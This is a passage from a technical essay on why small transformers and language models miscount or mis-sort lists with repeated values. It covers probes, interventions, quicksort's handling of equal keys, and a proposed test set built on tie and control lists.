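Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly counted ten different words but miscounted ten repetitions of "apple". This suggests that repeats are especially hard for them to count, but each result comes from a single prompt. Venkatesh ran every prompt with ten random seeds, but the ten runs were identical because the models always chose their most likely answer. The difficulty also depended on the format. When commas separated the words, Llama-3.2-1B miscounted the different words too, giving 14.

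Venkatesh tested whether attention collapses onto a few of the copies by measuring the entropy of the last prompt token's attention to the words in the list. Entropy is higher when attention is more even, and perfectly even attention to ten words gives $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. For ten apples, the entropy averaged over all layers ranged from 2.04 to 2.17, equivalent to even attention over about eight or nine words. Attention was as even in the models that failed as in those that succeeded, so a collapse can't explain the difference between them. However, the average could hide a collapse in a single head.

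Even without a collapse, attention may not preserve the number of copies, because the average of identical vectors is the same however many there are. In all five models, however, the token that starts every sequence received the most attention, so it could have been the reference token that makes it possible to recover the count.

### Whether the count is still there

More direct evidence comes from linear probes, simple formulas that researchers fit to predict a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Venkatesh fitted one for each layer, using 13 prompts with 3 to 15 copies of a word. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes predicted the number of copies almost perfectly ($R^2 > 0.99$) from the first layer onward. The probes did somewhat worse on the other models, but they could still recover the count at the layers where the wrong answers formed. If this is right, attention passes on the number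 of copies and the failure occurs later.

The probes may have picked up the length of the list rather than the number of copies, though, because the two are always equal in these 13 prompts. A vector that reflects the length of the prompt would let a probe predict the number of copies even if the model had never compared one word with another. The two numbers differ in a list with nine apples and a banana, and Qwen2.5-3B answered 10 for it, which is the length of the list. Venkatesh doesn't report probe results for such lists.

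Venkatesh looked for where the wrong answer formed by applying the unembedding matrix to the vectors at intermediate layers and checking which number had the highest logit. In Llama-3.2-1B, 12 ranked highest before the feed-forward part of layer 14, and 8 ranked highest after it. Venkatesh concludes that the feed-forward part overwrites a correctly encoded count with a fixed wrong answer. But 12 ranked highest before layer 14's feed-forward part for every list tested from 8 to 15 words, so the correct count had not become the leading answer by that point.

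The interventions only partly support the conclusion. When Venkatesh set the output of that feed-forward part to zero, Llama-3.2-1B still gave a wrong answer for all six list lengths tested. But in Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the output of a late feed-forward part with its average on lists of different words produced correct answers for 8, 9 and 11 copies, and answers that were off by one for 10, 12 and 15. At least in the larger Llama model, then, information about the length or the count had reached the late layers, but a later step kept it out of the answer.

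The kind of token also affected the count. Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 for ten copies of "apple", "cat", "the", "a" or "X", but correctly counted ten 1s and ten 0s. For ten 7s it answered 9. If attention merged identical tokens, digits should have been as hard to count as words. Venkatesh compared words and digits only in this model, but the result suggests that trouble with repeated words may not carry over to sorting numbers.

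Sorting also requires less of a model than these questions do, because the model doesn't have to state the number ten. It only has to determine after each apple whether to output another.

### Counting without repeats

Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, which shows that models can miscount lists even when no items repeat. They asked seven larger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters, to count the items in lists of 3 to 15 different items. The items were common words, rare words, words from other languages or random strings. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts and made many mistakes.

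The mistakes differed between models. Qwen2.5-32B counted all lists of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. When Llama-3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. If attention became gradually less accurate at tracking items as lists grew, accuracy should fall steadily with length rather than drop at odd lengths and recover at even ones.

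All seven models counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 percentage points, even though each string took about four times as many tokens. Ait Hou and colleagues mention that the strings are more distinctive. This is compatible with a weaker version of the attention explanation, in which more similar items are harder to keep apart. Identical items would be the extreme case, but the study didn't include them.

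In this study, too, linear probes recovered the correct count in 85 to 96% of the cases where a model answered incorrectly. Probes trained on shuffled labels were right about 7% of the time. Every item is counted, so the correct answer is the length of the list, and the problem with Venkatesh's probes doesn't arise. But a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for every longer list.

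Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the answers by reversing the output of a late feed-forward layer and halving its size. On lists with an odd number of items, this fixed 20 to 25% of the errors in two Qwen models but only about 5% in Gemma 2 27B, which made the same kind of error. In Qwen2.5-32B, it fixed 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Models that give the same wrong answers may therefore fail for different reasons, and Venkatesh's late-layer explanation may not extend to other models.

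Changing the prompt so that the models had to list the items one by one before giving the number had a much larger effect, raising accuracy to between 97 and 100% in the three models tested. Numbering the items would also give identical copies different labels, but no one has tested this on the lists of apples. A model that sorts a list already writes its items out one at a time, but without such labels.

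### When a run looks like a single token

In one well-documented case, attention fails to track copies of a repeated word. Some language models, when told to repeat a word, eventually stop and produce unrelated text. Yona and colleagues traced this to the "attention sink", the unusually high attention that later layers give to the first token of a sequence.

In LLaMA-2, the first attention layer gives the first token a recognisable output. The layer's heads attend mainly to tokens other than the current one, but the causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself. A few neurons respond to this output by making the token's vector very large, and later heads then attend to it strongly.

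When one word repeats many times in a row, an attention head that attends to other tokens has almost nothing to attend to except copies of the current one. Its output is then nearly the same as for a single token, so the layer marks each copy as if it were the first token. When Yona and colleagues disabled the neurons that enlarge the vectors, the vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens shrank, which is good evidence that the same mechanism enlarges both.

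This confusion requires very long runs. Yona and colleagues give 450 repeats for LLaMA-1, 1,000 for LLaMA-2, 1,200 for a Mistral model and 4,000 for Llama 3. The softmax formula suggests why short runs don't cause it. If five other tokens precede the run and every token has the same score, those five receive a third of the attention after ten copies but only 1% after 500. Heads that score other tokens higher would need more copies, because an earlier token that outscores each copy by 5 has as much weight as 148 of them.

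The effect also varies. In LLaMA-2, repeating "Another", "bit" or "dust" didn't produce it, and the first attention layer worked differently in the other models. All of these models are now old. Even where the confusion occurs, it could affect sorting only on lists with hundreds of copies of one value. SortBench's doubled lists have two copies of each item, and the longest lists in *Graph of Thoughts* have about 13 of each digit.

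## Which sorting invariants a tie failure shows to be missing

When a model sorts [3, 3, 5] wrongly, its first wrong output narrows down which part of selection sort's loop invariant has failed, because each kind of error breaks a different part. Under this invariant, the output after $k$ steps holds the $k$ smallest elements in order, counted with multiplicity, and the remainder is the input minus the output.

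| Symptom | Example on [3, 3, 5] | Property that fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropped copy | 3, 5, … | All copies of a value come before any larger value |
| Extra copy | 3, 3, 3 | No value occurs more often in the output than in the input |
| Invented value | 3, 3, 4 | Every output value occurs in the input |
| Early end | 3, 3, end | The remainder is empty when the output stops |
| Decrease | 3, 5, 3 | No output is smaller than the one before it |

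Only models that choose when to stop, such as language models, can end their output early. The small sorters output as many numbers as they receive, so they replace each copy they drop with an extra or invented number. A finished output therefore often has several symptoms at once. The output 3, 5, 3 ends in a decrease, but the error came one step earlier, when the model output 5 instead of the second 3.

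To avoid this confusion, a tester can classify each output by its first wrong number $w$. Let $t$ be the number just before $w$ and $c$ the correct number at $w$'s position.

- If $w < t$, the output decreases.
- If $w = t$, it has an extra copy of $t$.
- If $t < w < c$, the model invented $w$, because the input contains nothing between $t$ and $c$.
- If $w > c$, the model dropped a copy of $c$.

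[3, 5, 3] and [3, 5, 5] then count as dropped copies. Of the four wrong outputs that Qi and Zhong published, two contain an invented value, one has an extra copy and one drops a copy.

### What the next-larger rule maintains

The next-larger rule has a weaker invariant. After $k$ steps, its output holds the $k$ smallest distinct values in order. As long as the rule is defined, its output therefore never decreases, contains only input values and never has more copies of a value than the input does. But the invariant doesn't cover multiplicity, and the rule outputs only one copy of each value.

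The rule also keeps no record of the remaining multiset, though most of that record would be redundant. If the output so far is correct and ends in $t$, the remaining multiset consists of the input elements greater than $t$ and $r$ more copies of $t$. A sorter can find the larger elements in the input at each step. The only other information it needs to choose the next output is whether $r$ is zero. In lists without repeated values, $r$ is always zero, so training on them never rewards a model for computing it. Yan and colleagues' network does keep the whole remaining multiset, in a mask outside the transformer.

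### Equal keys in quicksort

Ties also cause problems in conventional sorting programs, but usually by slowing them down. Quicksort picks one element as a pivot, moves smaller elements to its left and larger ones to its right, and sorts the two parts in the same way. Elements equal to the pivot can go on either side without affecting the result.

Repeated values can greatly affect quicksort's speed. Suppose a simple version moves only strictly smaller elements to the left of the pivot. In an array of identical elements, it puts everything except the pivot on the right. Each pass removes only one element, so sorting $n$ elements takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. For 100,000 elements that is about 5 billion, compared with roughly 1.7 million if every pass halved the array.

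Robert Sedgewick analysed quicksort on equal keys in 1977, but widely used software continued to handle them badly. *Engineering a Sort Function* (Bentley and McIlroy, 1993) describes a replacement for qsort, the C library's sorting function. A version written at Berkeley in 1983 took quadratic time on random zeros and ones, because its scans ran past elements equal to the pivot instead of stopping at them. Bentley and McIlroy's first version avoided quadratic time but was eight times slower than an older Unix qsort on 100,000 random zeros and ones. A user objected that many people sort in order to bring equal elements together. Bentley and McIlroy then divided the array into elements smaller than, equal to and larger than the pivot, and did not process the equal ones again. The final version was about twice as fast as the older qsort on random zeros and ones.

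Ties didn't make these programs lose elements, because quicksort works by swapping elements, which can't change the multiset. But a sorting transformer can output any token in its vocabulary at each position, so it has to learn to preserve the multiset.

A quicksort that builds new lists isn't guaranteed to keep every copy of a repeated value either. Voigtländer (2020), in *Knuth's 0-1-Principle*, describes quicksort as splitting the remaining elements into those smaller than the pivot and those "greater or equal". If a programmer writes "greater" instead, the program turns [3, 3, 5] into [3, 5]. It still sorts every list of distinct values correctly, so tests on such lists would never expose the mistake.

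### Testing stability with labels

Bentley and McIlroy's qsort isn't stable, and they don't count this as a fault because its specification doesn't require it to preserve the order of equal elements. No test of the outputs can determine whether a transformer that sorts bare numbers is stable. Swapping the two 3s in [3, 3, 5] changes neither the input nor the output.

Labels make the order of equal numbers visible. The vocabulary contains tokens such as 3a, 3b and 5a, and the task is to sort by number alone while keeping equal numbers in their input order.

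| Input | Stable output | Output if the model orders ties by label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3a, 3b, 5a | 3a, 3b, 5a | 3a, 3b, 5a |
| 3b, 3a, 5a | 3b, 3a, 5a | 3a, 3b, 5a |

The first input alone would not distinguish the two models, so the test has to include the labels in different orders. If $m$ elements share a number, their labels can appear in $m!$ orders, and a model that sorts ties by label gets only one of them right. The tie-break in *Tracr*, which adds a small multiple of the position to each key, would get all of them right.

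However, labels also remove the difficulty of bare ties, because 3a and 3b are different tokens and a model could output both without repeating a token. A labelled test therefore measures stability but not multiplicity, unless some lists contain the same labelled token twice.

### Three objections

A model trained on distinct lists may be correct for its own task even if it fails on ties, just as a program isn't faulty when it fails on inputs that violate its stated precondition. The next-larger rule is a correct way to sort distinct lists. But interpretability researchers often make claims about procedures as well as outputs. Gatmiry and colleagues describe a recurring hope in the field that networks trained on well-understood tasks will rediscover familiar algorithms. Selection sort and the next-larger rule give the same output on every distinct list, so behaviour on such lists can't support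 the claim that a model has rediscovered selection sort.

The objection also doesn't apply to failures within the task. A shuffled run of 32 consecutive integers has no repeated values, so it falls within the task, although its expected frequency in training is only about $10^{-39}$. Gatmiry and colleagues' models that relied on one attention layer made errors on such runs even when trained on lists of length 32.

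A failure on unfamiliar input could come from weights that training left arbitrary, rather than from a missing invariant. This is a serious worry for some lists with ties. Among ten different numbers from 0 to 50, the $k$-th smallest, counting from zero, always lies between $k$ and $41+k$. A list with five 0s therefore puts 0s at sorted positions where training never put one. Tied values from 9 to 41 avoid this problem, because each can occur at every position in a sorted list of different numbers.

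With such a value, much less is new to the model. Suppose a list contains 20, 20 and 25, and the model has just output the first 20. It now has to compare a 20 with other 20s and with a 25, as it often did in training, so the relevant entries of the QK and OV tables are well trained. The only difference is that three 20s are in view instead of two, which raises their joint score by 0.41. If the model confidently outputs 25, and also skips the second copy of other tied values, the most likely explanation is that it is applying the rule it learned. Arbitrary weights would more likely cause errors that vary with the value and the random seed.

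A researcher could check further by retraining the model with ties only among even numbers, so that repetition itself is familiar, and then testing it on repeated odd numbers. If the model sorted these correctly, it would have learned to use multiplicity for values it had never seen repeated. If it could sort repeated even numbers but not repeated odd ones, it would probably have learned to repeat particular tokens.

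The remaining objection is that models trained on ties also fail occasionally, which suggests that an invariant may hold approximately and that calling it present or absent is too crude. On a single list, the invariant either holds after every step or it doesn't, but it can hold exactly on some lists and fail on others. This is because a network computes approximate quantities, and small errors in them often leave the output unchanged. In the order-statistic rule, for example, the correct number leads its neighbours by ½, so the output is exactly right as long as the errors in that lead stay below ½.

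Attention can impose a similar limit, as in the minimum-finding task of Gatmiry and colleagues. If the minimum's attention score is 3 higher than that of each copy of the second-smallest value, the minimum gets more attention than 20 copies combined, but less than 21.

Which ties a model fails on matters more than whether it fails on any. A model that does not use multiplicity should fail on nearly every tie below the largest value, including ties of only two, and it is reasonable to call the invariant missing. A model that computes an approximate count should fail mainly where the margin is small, so describing the lists on which the invariant holds is more accurate than calling it missing.

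### Reading the circuit and intervening on it

A dropped copy alone doesn't show which procedure caused it. The next-larger rule drops the second 3 from [3, 3, 5], and so does an order-statistic rule that gives each 3 less than three-quarters of its proper weight. At $k = 1$, the slope of the score just above 3 is $1.5 - 2w$, where $w$ is the weight of each 3. This slope should be negative, but it becomes positive when $w$ falls below 0.75.

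Models that behave alike can also use different numbers of layers. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 50 four-layer models with the same initial scale in every layer. Some needed two attention layers to sort, some three and some all four. One-layer models with two heads also sorted lists longer than those in training. Two-layer models with one head per layer did this reliably only when they used both layers.

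A tester can predict a failure by reading the weights. If the high entries of the QK table all lie above the current value and the OV table copies the attended value, the model should drop duplicates at every tie below the largest value. *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List* asked for adversarial examples and an explanation of how and why they work, so a tester can check the reading of the weights against the examples.

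However, attention patterns alone can mislead. In preliminary experiments with positional embeddings, Gatmiry and colleagues found models that relied on each token attending to itself to sort accurately. The lists had no ties, so the models can't have been using this attention to track repeated values. If a model trained on lists with ties showed the same pattern, a researcher could easily conclude that it was tracking them.

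Interventions can establish whether attention to a token causes the output. In 23 two-layer models trained on lists of 32 numbers from 1 to 512, Gatmiry and colleagues forced an attention layer to attend to a chosen token and measured how often the prediction changed to that token. When they redirected the second layer, the prediction changed to the chosen token close to 100% of the time at every gap size. They also redirected the first layer's direct contribution to the output, leaving the second layer's input unchanged. The results varied widely between models at the smallest gap, and this path lost its influence at larger gaps. In many of their models that rely on both layers, the first layer alone was enough to step to a value 1 larger.

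The same technique could locate the fault in a one-layer model that drops copies. After the model outputs the first 3 from [3, 3, 5], a researcher could force the head to attend to a 3 in the input. If the model then outputs 3 again, its OV circuit can repeat a value, and the fault is in where the head attends. If it still doesn't output 3, some other path is suppressing the repeat, perhaps the direct path from the current token to the logits. The researcher could also mask one of the input 3s from the head. If the logits barely change at any step, the second copy has almost no influence on the output.

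A forced attention pattern may be unfamiliar to the model, so the objection about arbitrary weights also applies here. When Gatmiry and colleagues forced the first layer of the two-layer models to attend to a chosen value, the second layer usually attended to a value between that one and the current one. They suggest that the first layer supplies an upper bound for the search. But the pattern broke down when the chosen value was very close to the current one. A tied copy is equal to the current value, so the usual pattern is a poor guide to how these models would handle ties.

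### A test set for ties

Bentley and McIlroy tested qsort with a program that systematically generated difficult arrays. It used four array lengths and five arrangements, such as a repeating sawtooth and a long plateau of equal elements. In several arrangements, a parameter that rose in powers of two controlled the number of different values. The program sorted six versions of each array, including one fully reversed and one with only the front half reversed. With two number types, this made 2,520 tests. The program reported any sort that used too many comparisons, and it checked every result against that of a trusted sort, which exposed several bugs.

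A test for sorting transformers could use a similar grid. The table gives suitable settings for a model that sorts ten numbers from 0 to 50.

| What varies | Settings | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplicity of the tied value | 2, 3, 5, 9 | An approximate count may work for two copies but not for nine |
| Tied value | 9, 20, 30, 41 | Different heads may handle different ranges |
| Place of the tied value | smallest, middle, largest | The next-larger rule is undefined after the largest value |
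| Gap after the tie | 1, 5, 10, 25 | Large gaps cause errors even without ties |
| Number of distinct values | 2, 5, 9 | With fewer values, more of the output consists of repeats |

Not every combination of multiplicity and number of distinct values is possible. If only one value is repeated, its multiplicity $m$ fixes the number of distinct values at $11 - m$. The two can vary separately only if other values repeat as well. For example, a list with one pair and eight single values has nine distinct values and a list of five pairs has five, but no value occurs more than twice in either.

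Each list should appear in several input orders, with the tied copies next to each other in some and far apart in others. The tester should also repeat the test on several models trained from different initial weights, since these models can learn different procedures.

The most important control is a set of lists that have no repeated values but do have values close together. A tie is a gap of zero, so a model that can't separate neighbouring values may fail on ties for that reason alone. For each list with a tie, the tester can make a matching control list by replacing the copies with consecutive numbers that end at the tied value.

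| List | Sorted values |
| --- | --- |
| Tie | 6, 11, 20, 20, 20, 27, 31, 36, 42, 48 |
| Control | 6, 11, 18, 19, 20, 27, 31, 36, 42, 48 |

Both lists go from 20 to 27, so the gap after the tie is the same. If a model fails on both, the cause may be close values rather than repeated ones. If it sorts the control correctly but drops a 20 from the other list, closeness is a much less likely explanation. Bentley and McIlroy's program had a similar "dithered" version, which turned many equal elements into close ones by adding between 0 and 4 to each element according to its position.

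Large gaps need a separate control, a list of distinct values with the same gap. Gatmiry and colleagues tested models on numbers up to 256 and found that the models handled gaps below 16 perfectly, but the limit could be lower for a model with a different range.

The model should generate its output freely, because teacher forcing puts back every copy that the model drops. The main score is the multiset difference $D$, the total mismatch in how often each number appears, which Besta and colleagues included in their error score. If the output has the same length as the input, the number of lost elements equals the number gained, and each is $D/2$. For the list with three 20s, the next-larger rule outputs 6, 11, 20, 27, 31, 36, 42, 48 and then two numbers that the rule does not determine. If neither is a 20, two copies are lost and $D = 4$. Scoring by position would give an accuracy of 30%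 to 50%, because the missing copies shift all the later numbers out of place.

$D$ ignores order, so it is zero for the output 3, 5, 3. The tester therefore has to report any decreases in the output separately, much as SortBench separates order from faithfulness. Recording the first wrong number as well shows how each error began, before the model had to continue from its own mistake.

### The zero-one principle

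A sorting network, which is a fixed sequence of comparators, needs a much smaller test. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. *Sorting networks* (Lang, 2023) takes this principle from Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. For ten elements, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ lists of 0s and 1s, compared with $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ orderings of ten different numbers.

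The proof uses functions $f$ that never reverse an order, so that $a \le b$ implies $f(a) \le f(b)$. For any such function,

$$f(\min(a,b)) = \min(f(a), f(b)), \qquad f(\max(a,b)) = \max(f(a), f(b)).$$

Applying $f$ to the numbers before a comparator therefore gives the same result as applying it afterwards. A network $N$ consists of comparators, so $N(f(a)) = f(N(a))$, where $f(a)$ is the list $a$ with $f$ applied to each element.

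Suppose that $N$ fails to sort some list $a$. Its output $b = N(a)$ then has a position where $b_k > b_{k+1}$. Let $f$ turn every number below $b_k$ into 0 and every other number into 1. Then $f(b_k) = 1$ and $f(b_{k+1}) = 0$, so the list $f(b)$ is out of order. Because $f$ never reverses the order of two numbers, $f(b) = N(f(a))$, and $f(a)$ contains only 0s and 1s. So a network that fails on some list also fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

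For example, a faulty network for three numbers compares positions 1 and 2, then positions 2 and 3. It turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. The output decreases from 2 to 1, so $f$ turns numbers below 2 into 0 and the rest into 1. The input becomes [1, 1, 0], which the network turns into [1, 0, 1], also out of order.

*A generalization of the 0-1 principle for sorting* (Rajasekaran and Sen, 2005) gives a version of the principle for a single permutation. A network sorts the permutation correctly if it sorts every list made by choosing a cut-off and replacing the values above it with 1 and the rest with 0. For [3, 2, 1], these lists are [1, 1, 0] and [1, 0, 0], ignoring lists of all 0s or all 1s.

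Any list of three or more 0s and 1s contains a tie. So if a network correctly sorts all lists with ties, it also correctly sorts lists of distinct values. The earlier continuity argument gives the converse.

### Two-valued lists as a test for transformers

The principle fails even for many ordinary programs. Voigtländer points out that quicksort, insertion sort and merge sort compare two elements and get a yes or no, whereas programs in Knuth's narrower class can only compare and swap them. A program that can branch on the answers could sort any list with at most two different values and return every other list unchanged. It would pass all 1,024 tests but fail on [2, 1, 3].

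If 3s replace the 0s and 5s replace the 1s in a comparator network's input, the same replacement happens in its output. This is an example of the equation $N(f(a)) = f(N(a))$, which need not hold for a transformer because it isn't built from comparators. A transformer learns a separate vector for each of the tokens 0, 1, 3 and 5, so correct outputs for 0s and 1s don't guarantee correct outputs for 3s and 5s. Urdshals and Urdshals found models whose two heads handled separate ranges of numbers, and lists of 0s and 1s would probably test only one of those heads. A transformer can also output a number that isn't in the input, which a comparator network can't do.

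Lists with only two distinct values are still a demanding test if together they cover every pair of values. When a list of ten such numbers is sorted, eight of the outputs repeat the one before, and the single change has to come at the right place. If a model follows the order-statistic rule approximately, the errors from identical copies can also add up, with few other values to offset them.

All four wrong outputs that Qi and Zhong published came from lists with exactly two different values. A test of every list of one to ten digits with at most two different values would have included all four of those lists. There are 91,270 such lists, counting every order, which is less than a tenth of the million random lists it took to find two failures in the bidirectional model. With numbers from 0 to 50, there are 1,303,101 such lists of length ten, which is still few enough to test on a small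 model.

A model could sort every two-valued list correctly and still skip the 5 in [3, 5, 7, 7, 7, 7]. A two-valued list such as [5, 7, 7, 7, 7] can show whether repeated copies of a larger value make the model skip the correct value at the first output. Testing whether they make it skip the correct value after it has output a smaller one requires a list with at least three different values.
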